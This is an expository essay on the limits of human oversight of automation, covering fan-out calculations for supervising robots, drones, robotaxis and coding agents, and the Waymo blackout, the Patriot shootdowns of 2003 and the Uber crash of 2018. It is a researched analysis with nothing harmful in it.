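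Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more detailed models would need enormous amounts of human performance data matched to the conditions of each new design. They quoted a 1985 review that said these data did not exist and "probably never will". They preferred to build prototypes, test them in realistic settings and draw principles from the results. This is good advice for a nuclear plant with its own simulator, but it doesn't much help a designer who has to make a decision soon.

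They also examined the four experiments in the meta-analysis that hadn't used students. Two tested military personnel, though one of those groups was new to the task, and neither showed an effect on situation awareness. Another tested air traffic controllers, and was the only one of the four included in the result for performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis scored it as showing no effect. The 20 controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

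The fourth study tested airline pilots in a realistic simulator with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. They did better with the aid than without it when its information was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. This suggests that expertise does not remove the problem. But following bad advice is a different failure from being slow to take over, and there is stronger evidence that experts are prone to the first than to the second.

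Student experiments are good for isolating a cause because the experimenter can change the automation, keep everything else the same, and repeat the failure until there are enough results to analyse. But the students have known the system for a few hours at most, and the failures usually happen at random, so the students can't learn to predict them. Professionals often know which conditions cause problems for their equipment. A study in a realistic simulator lets them use that knowledge, but it has few crews, and so many things happen at once that it is hard to tell what caused a result.

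Accident records do include experienced operators and real consequences. One critic examined a 2019 list of 26 accidents and incidents involving aircraft automation and counted 58% in which pilots were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. The problem therefore also occurs outside the laboratory. But we can't tell from the list whether more automation makes it more common, because nobody counted the flights on which pilots noticed that something was wrong and dealt with it.

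Recent reviews of driving studies describe a similar disagreement. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to pool studies that disagreed about whether partial automation changes drivers' workload and how often they look away from the road. De Winter and colleagues cite several cases in which automated driving improved situation awareness. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive, probably because they no longer have to spend effort on steering.

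Researchers also disagree about whether situation awareness is worth measuring. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends it against critics who say that the measures correlate poorly with performance. If the critics are right, experimenters should focus more on whether people recover from a failure, which only half of the 18 experiments measured.

Very rare failures are the hardest to study by any of these methods. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours. If twenty professionals each watched it for an eight-hour shift, they would produce 160 hours of data and probably see no failures. Recording 20 failures at that rate would take 20,000 hours, or 2,500 shifts. Experimenters therefore make failures far more common than they are at work, and people usually get better at detecting them after the first one. The results may well overestimate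 how reliably an overseer would detect a failure after watching the same machine work correctly for months.

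## One operator supervising many machines

If a machine fails only once in 1,000 hours, its overseer has little to do, so an employer has a reason to give that person more machines. Robotaxi companies already share a small remote staff among thousands of cars, and many programmers run several coding agents at once. Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one operator can supervise at once. They estimate it with a simple formula that usually gives too high a number.

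### Neglect time and interaction time

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes a robot that drives in whatever direction its user chooses until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops. The user can ignore it only for a while. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps performing acceptably without attention, by a standard that someone must set in advance. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get the machine working acceptably again, including the time to find out what is wrong, choose a remedy and give the command.

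Suppose a machine runs for 12 minutes unattended and then needs 3 minutes of review (both numbers are invented). Each cycle lasts 15 minutes and occupies the operator for 3 of them, which is a fifth of the time, so five such machines would occupy the operator completely. In general, one machine takes up a share of the operator's time equal to the interaction time divided by the length of the whole cycle. The fan-out is the number of shares of that size that fit into all of the operator's time:

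**fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time = 1 + neglect time / interaction time**

With the numbers above, the fan-out is 1 + 12/3 = 5. A car with an ordinary driver has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about 1.

A designer can raise the fan-out by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction time, but changing one often changes the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. Its user might spend so long writing the logic that they would have less time for other robots. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next tree, but the robot may get less done.

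### Time spent waiting

*An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) points out that the formula assumes machines request help one at a time and get it immediately. It also assumes that the operator is never idle while a machine needs attention and always picks the right machine to help.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, relax these assumptions by adding the time that machines spend waiting for a person. A machine may wait while the operator decides what to do about it, while the operator finishes with another machine, or while the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Interaction time already includes the wait for a decision, so only the queue and the unnoticed problem count as extra waiting:

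**fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)**

The operator in the example may also need 2 minutes to remember what the machine was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of interaction time, while Nehme and Cummings list it as a wait, but either way the fan-out falls from 5 to 1 + 12/(3 + 2) = 3.4. If each machine also waits an average of 3 minutes before the operator notices it, the fan-out falls to 1 + 12/8 = 2.5.

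This correction is rough because a machine waiting in a queue doesn't use the operator's attention, and because the length of the queue depends on the number of machines, which the formula is supposed to predict. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more cautious upper limit, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

### Robots in a maze, drones in a simulator

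*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) reported a series of races with cash prizes. Eight people at a time raced to find 10 targets in a maze, each using 18 simulated robots. Eighteen was deliberately more than anyone could handle, so the average number of robots in motion gave an estimate of the fan-out.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
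| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Better software raised the fan-out, but so did a maze with fewer obstacles, which nearly doubled it for the robots that planned. A fan-out measured in one environment may therefore be badly wrong for another.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone and timing how long it made progress. The results were consistently too long. Videotapes showed that people redirected a robot early if they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave it short, easy goals if they didn't trust it with longer ones. A person may therefore leave a machine alone for much less time than it could run unaided. These robots never crashed, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

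Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Participants replanned routes when something unexpected happened and made sure each drone reached its target on time. They had one of four kinds of computer help: a table of the schedule, a graphical timeline, a timeline with suggestions for avoiding busy periods, or a timeline with automatic arming and firing that the operator had 30 seconds to veto.

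The drones' waits averaged 35 seconds in a queue, 81.5 seconds while the operator worked out a solution, and 263.7 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. This last kind made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% when firing was automatic, which left the operator with the least to do, and by up to 67% otherwise. People who got suggestions from the computer did particularly badly in the harder sessions, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

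The study had only three people for each kind of help, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to real drones. The software also recorded a problem as unnoticed whenever the operator was doing nothing, which could include thinking about the problem. But unnoticed problems account for so much of the waiting that some misclassification would probably not change the main result.

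### What an average leaves out

Because the formula uses averages, it assumes that the five machines need help one at a time. If they instead need help at random moments and the reviews vary randomly in length, with exponential distributions that still average 12 and 3 minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 3.7 minutes. That is longer than the average review, even though the operator is idle for a fifth of the time. With three machines, the average wait is about 1.4 minutes.

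If the five machines took turns perfectly, the operator would be busy every minute of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping to that limit would reduce the number of machines from five to 3.5, before allowing any time for the operator to regain context.

A storm or a software fault can make every machine need help at the same moment, which is worse than a few machines needing help at once by chance. The average neglect time on a normal day doesn't predict how many machines one operator can handle in that situation.

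Undetected errors distort the calculation in a worse way. Neglect time ends when performance becomes unacceptable, so measuring it depends on someone being able to tell when that happens. This was easy with the robots in the maze, because they stopped. Olsen and Goodrich describe a harder case, in which a robot moves quickly towards its target but into a dead end, so it is doing well by the obvious measure. If a machine makes mistakes without stopping, its neglect time will seem very long, and the formula will give too high a number of machines for one operator.

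The formula also gives every machine equal weight. If four drones are circling and a fifth is about to fire at the wrong target, the operator has to attend to the fifth first. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation* (2011) that failing to attend to high-priority tasks in time can be catastrophic. An operator can take the most urgent machine first instead of the one that has waited longest, but only if they know which machine is most urgent.

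### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have tried this arrangement on public roads. When a car's software has low confidence about how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who might confirm that a lane is closed or approve a way around an obstruction. Unlike a safety driver, who sits in the car and watches the road, the assistant gets involved only when a request arrives.

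*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected answers from seven American companies. Their remote assistants generally don't steer, brake or accelerate, but Tesla's can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo, the largest operator, told Congress that it had never used remote driving on the road, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of its American staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a lane, but had done so only in training.

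All seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. An assistant who only gives advice can evidently still affect what the car does.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars as of 17 February 2026, or about 43 cars per assistant. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. By the original formula, a fan-out of 43 requires a neglect time at least 42 times as long as the interaction time. If an answer takes 1 minute, each car can ask a question at most about once every 42 minutes.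 The real ratio is lower because some of the cars are parked at any given time. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the cars meet this condition, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their assistants help.

It also helps to let any free assistant take any question, because a few requests arriving at once then won't cause much of a queue. The senator's office worries more about distance, noting that a signal takes 250 milliseconds one way between a Waymo car and an assistant overseas, compared with 150 within the United States. The extra tenth of a second matters little when the car is standing still, and it is tiny compared with the time the car may wait for a free assistant.

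### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The software sometimes also asks an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company added these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog built up.

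Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The company reports no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above usual and answers slowed, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, including some that had nothing to do with signals. After over 96% of these stops, the cars eventually drove on by themselves. After the other stops, staff or emergency workers had to move the cars by hand. This happened at least 63 times, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), the county transport authority's account of a public hearing.

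The city's records show how some of those stops affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked traffic at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests, and firefighters had to move it. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, presumably because cancelling rides didn't move cars that were already stuck. The city concedes that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

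Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. At the hearing in March, Waymo said the surge in requests for remote assistance had also slowed the hotline. As a result, emergency workers who could see the blocked streets had trouble getting Waymo to clear them.

Most of the conditions for useful control were in place. The software had flagged the problem, an assistant could probably have understood it quickly, and the car would have acted on the answer. But there weren't enough assistants to answer in time. Suppose an answer takes 1 minute and each car in the blackout needs one every 10 minutes. The fan-out falls to 1 + 10/1 = 11, so 70 assistants could look after 770 cars. That is fewer than the 829 that passed through the area, and it leaves no assistants for other cities.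 The two times are invented, and the figure of 70 assistants dates from two months later, but the example shows how a staff large enough for normal conditions can become too small within an hour.

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, calling Waymo's San Francisco outage an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Cars in such a jam have to be moved in the right order, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each car as a separate case. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Cummings, whose model had added queues to the formula 17 years earlier, said the outage showed the need to regulate how companies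 use remote assistance.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. Removing some of these human checks lengthens the neglect time when assistants are busiest. Little is lost if assistants nearly always approved, but neither of Waymo's accounts gives the number of times an assistant told a car to wait. The city wants the regulator to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling from September, deals with permits, exemptions and airports, and leaves the proceeding open.

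### Several coding agents at once

Programmers choose how many agents to run at once, as there is no official ratio. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly run several agents for *ParallelPilot*, all from the team's own research organization. Eight typically ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. Each person's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who could assign small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

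They usually started another session because they were waiting for the first. Fan-out relies on the same reasoning, that an operator can interact with one machine during another's neglect time. The spare time soon ran out. One developer who ran five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". Others didn't notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, forgot which window held which task, or struggled to resume a task after an interruption. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators lost time in much the same ways.

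So the version of the formula that includes waiting times describes supervising coding agents fairly well. Waiting is also less dangerous here, because a coding agent paused for an answer doesn't block an ambulance. The formula is much less reliable for choosing a safe number of agents, mainly because interaction time isn't fixed. An agent that has worked for an hour leaves more to check than one that has worked for 12 minutes.

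Suppose the user needs 1 minute of review for every 4 minutes of the agent's work, plus 2 minutes to regain context. If the agent runs for 12 minutes, the fan-out is 3.4, as before. If it runs for 60 minutes, the user spends 15 minutes on review and 2 on regaining context, so the fan-out is 1 + 60/17 = 4.5. The fan-out never reaches 5, however long the agent runs, because longer runs save the user only the time spent regaining context.

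One minute in four may be optimistic. Long and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. Reading everything an agent writes in one minute would therefore take six to nine minutes, which gives a fan-out of less than 1.2. Agents also spend time running tests, and much of what they write isn't worth reading. Even so, someone who supervises five of them is almost certainly checking only part of their work, and the formula doesn't measure whether they are checking the parts that matter most.

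It also treats the agents as independent. Two agents on the same project can make conflicting edits, or one may need something the other hasn't finished, so the user has to keep track of how the agents affect each other as well as what each one is doing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when agents interact.

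Long and colleagues built a tool to help with this, also called ParallelPilot. It plans which tasks depend on which, keeps a log of each session, and has a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. In an experiment, 16 developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment. They also found it easier to keep track of the agents and to recover context. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

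This is roughly what the formula predicts. A dashboard shortens the wait before somebody notices a stalled agent, but it doesn't make the agent's code quicker to check. Long and colleagues recommend that such tools also let developers return quickly from the summary to the code.

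## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

An overseer can run out of time even when watching a single machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three men aboard. Both times, the crew on duty had some power to prevent the shootdown.

Patriot is a ground-based system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptor missiles at them. Two soldiers in a van watch the displays. The software classifies each track (a moving object on the radar), for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and marks it with the corresponding symbol. A command post coordinates the batteries in a battalion.

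### What the crew could do in each mode

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode, at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and on the loop in automatic mode, at about level 6. The table includes two later variations.

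| Setting | If the crew does nothing | What the crew can do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Patriot doesn't fire | Authorize the launch |
| Automatic | Patriot fires | Halt the engagement |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | Patriot can't fire | Return the launchers to ready, after which Patriot fires unless someone halts it |
| Automatic with "Weapon Safe", added after 2003 | Patriot doesn't fire | Consent to the engagement |

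The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight.

Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to take part in every step, so crews switched to automatic. Patriot's apparent success, which outside scientists disputed, persuaded the Army to rely on that mode. Hawley objects that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, because operators have few chances to influence the software's decisions during an engagement.

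### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 am local time on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The main public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a board of inquiry.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The aircraft's flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles in use around the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Nobody fired an anti-radiation weapon at coalition ground systems during the war, according to a Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

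Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have corrected the mistake. In this system, a ground station sends a signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies. The Tornado didn't reply in Mode 4, the encrypted version. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might have given no warning in the cockpit. The equipment had passed its check before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The airmen could follow the procedures for a failed IFF only if they knew it had failed. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used, though the codes would have helped only if the fault had left the Tornado's Mode 1 working.

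The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters.)

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and received no IFF reply. The missing reply was already one of the criteria for assigning that symbol, so it was weaker confirmation than it may have seemed. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor killed both airmen instantly.

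The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. US Central Command found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

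The crew's decision time and the battery's operating mode are both uncertain. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the decision time as less than 10 seconds, in a passage about how fast crews must respond to ballistic missiles. The British figure is probably better, because the board was reconstructing this event and had statements from American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, while Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

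### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, units began to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the software in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted someone to check the target again before anything fired.

On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the battalion command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so Patriot fired from the first available launcher. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead.

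In Central Command's version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet for a missile, each became more confident because the others agreed, and the command post ordered the launch. That would mean the launch was intentional, whereas if Hawley is right, the system correctly carried out an instruction that the director didn't know he was giving.

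*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Texas television station, uses unnamed Army sources to compare the crew's response with another battery's. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery also saw the symbol for the F/A-18 flying with White's change to a missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived.

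Some of Riggs's details are doubtful, since he says in one place that the Tornado appeared on the radar as a ballistic missile and in another that it appeared as a cruise missile. But if the comparison is right, a crew that had similar equipment and saw a similar false symbol could avoid the error when it had time to check and was willing to wait.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question did not surprise Hawley, who had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode. That warning appeared in a working paper that became Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005).

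He concluded that the problem began with the design. Patriot's operators had the kind of leftover tasks that Bainbridge had warned about, and the developers hadn't properly established what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training and procedures didn't cover this, so the Army was relying on operators to catch errors it hadn't taught them to expect.

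Training made this worse. Crews practised fixed routines until they could perform them reliably, and the Army took this as evidence that they were ready for combat, but they got much less practice at judging ambiguous tracks. After 1991 the Army had also reduced training and the experience level of its crews, and it tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its culture encouraged crews to trust the system without question. Hawley identifies this as automation bias, which experimenters had already found among airline pilots.

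He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. The crew can veto the system's decisions but has no good basis for judging when to do so.

Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched crews train. Vane had asked how the Army got into this position, not for another detailed analysis of the two launches, so the team's diagnosis is stronger on the organization than on what the soldiers were thinking. Vane's phrase "absolute trust" also seems too strong. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, and Patriot evidently fired at very few of them. Some may have disappeared before anyone could act, but on the day after White's death, officers at one battery saw 15 missile symbols at once and chose not to fire.

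### What the Army changed

Hawley's team recommended that the Army redesign the automation and the operators' roles so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and that it develop crews with much more expertise.

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This made another mistaken launch much less likely, but a ballistic missile could easily hit before a battery received permission to fire. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot launches in 2017.

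The Army later added Weapon Safe, which requires explicit consent to an engagement but doesn't put the launchers on standby. It also tried a coordination centre in the battalion command post, so that the decision would no longer rest with two people in a van. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews to question the software's classifications.

Hawley reported that similar friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent" in a test of new software around 2006. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he described a successful trial of training that focused on expertise. Units could then get the extra equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important. He also quoted the Pentagon's head of operational testing, who had concluded that Patriot now required more expertise than the Army's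 training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley found that training was still not much longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

So the Army was better at changing when Patriot could fire than at improving the crew's judgement. With Weapon Safe, somebody has to consent before Patriot fires, but a false track can still mislead that person.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report on military AI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Weapon Safe is a partial counterexample, since it was introduced roughly two decades after Patriot was fielded. But it was introduced only after three deaths, which supports ARI's case for examining these design choices before the military buys a weapon.

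### Testing the four conditions

| Condition | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | No: the symbol and the silent IFF seemed to agree | No: several displays showed the same false missile |
| Understand it | No: little outside information or training on false alarms | No: the director apparently didn't realize that "ready" would mean "fire" |
| Act before the harm is done | Possibly, with a minute; hardly, with 10 seconds | Barely: there were only seconds |
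| Change the outcome | Yes: the crew could prevent the launch | Yes in principle: leave the launchers on standby, or abort the interceptor |

The crews noticed the tracks immediately, but nothing on the display made it obvious that the system had misclassified them. The crews could have stopped the attack, but they had no strong reason to think they should.

The option to abort was useful only if the crew had enough information to know when to use it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it thought there was enough evidence to abort after the launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and doubted that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

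Waiting was also more dangerous for a Patriot crew than it is for a robotaxi that stops until it gets an answer. It would probably have saved the Tornado, but a crew facing a real missile could have died by waiting. A longer veto period is therefore not always safer. The crew also needs a quick way to check the classification, such as the track's speed, and enough practice to use it under pressure.

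### Equipment or supervision?

The competing explanation is that the main faults were in identification equipment and communications, and that supervision was a secondary problem. The Tornado shootdown is good evidence for this. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch, however poorly the crew had been trained.

The Defense Science Board (2005) also listed Mode 4 first among the shortfalls it found. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The second shortfall was the failure to share information between air-defence systems, and the third was Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,500 flights, but they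 made up two of the 11 engagements by US batteries. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low error rate per flight can account for a large share of engagements.

But IFF equipment will sometimes fail, and part of the crew's job is to catch the resulting errors. Equipment failure also explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well than the Tornado's. If the track was false, as Hawley says, a working transponder on White's jet wouldn't necessarily have removed it. Communications don't offer a simple explanation either, because the Tornado's battery lacked information from other units, while in Central Command's account of the F/A-18, reports from other units made everyone more confident in the same mistake. Better links between units would help only if they brought in independent evidence.

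McCarthy (2013), in an MIT thesis on the Tornado, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, looks for the cause in interactions between the parts of the system, since an accident can happen even when no single part has failed. This approach fits the evidence well, and Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The approach is less helpful for deciding what to fix first. Reliable IFF was the most dependable remedy for the Tornado, but for the F/A-18 it was more important for the person giving the order to understand what the launchers would do.

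The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4 and giving operators more control. Faults in equipment and in human control can easily occur together. When the USS *Gettysburg* shot down one of the US Navy's own jets in 2024, investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025).

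## The Uber test car crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The person overseeing the car was looking down as it approached her, whereas the Patriot crews were watching their displays when they made their mistakes.

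The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It drove itself around a mapped 11-mile loop while a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber was aiming for Level 4 on SAE's scale, at which nobody has to take over. But the software was still in development, so Vasquez had to watch the road as constantly as the driver of a Level 2 car.

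### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Driving normally | Looks down |
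| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Changes to "other", an unknown object, and assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Changes to "bicycle", and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
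| 1.5 | 43.8 | Changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Changes to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and starts a one-second delay | Looking down |
| About 1 | 42 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

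Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before the software predicted a collision. Software needs an object's earlier positions to detect that it is crossing a road, but Uber's software discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. It then predicted the object's path from a general assumption, for instance that a vehicle in a lane will follow the lane. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

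Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. If braking within the software's limit could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

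Removing the delay alone would not have prevented this crash. Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact.

### How the driver became the last protection

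The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic braking system. Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car would avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow down a lot before hitting it. Uber had solved both technical problems by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash.

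Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had also put a second person in each car to note unusual events on a laptop. It then gave that task to the driver, who could record events on a tablet, which let the company run more cars. Other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB points out that a second person might have spotted the hazard and would have reminded the driver to do her job. The tablet also gave the driver a reason to look away from the road.

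A camera in each car recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody knows how common phone use was, but the company knew that some drivers did it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos before the crash. *Death By Uber 1*, by the human factors expert Marc Green, adds that at least one Uber supervisor had urged the company to bring back the second person, after cars with a lone driver often returned damaged.

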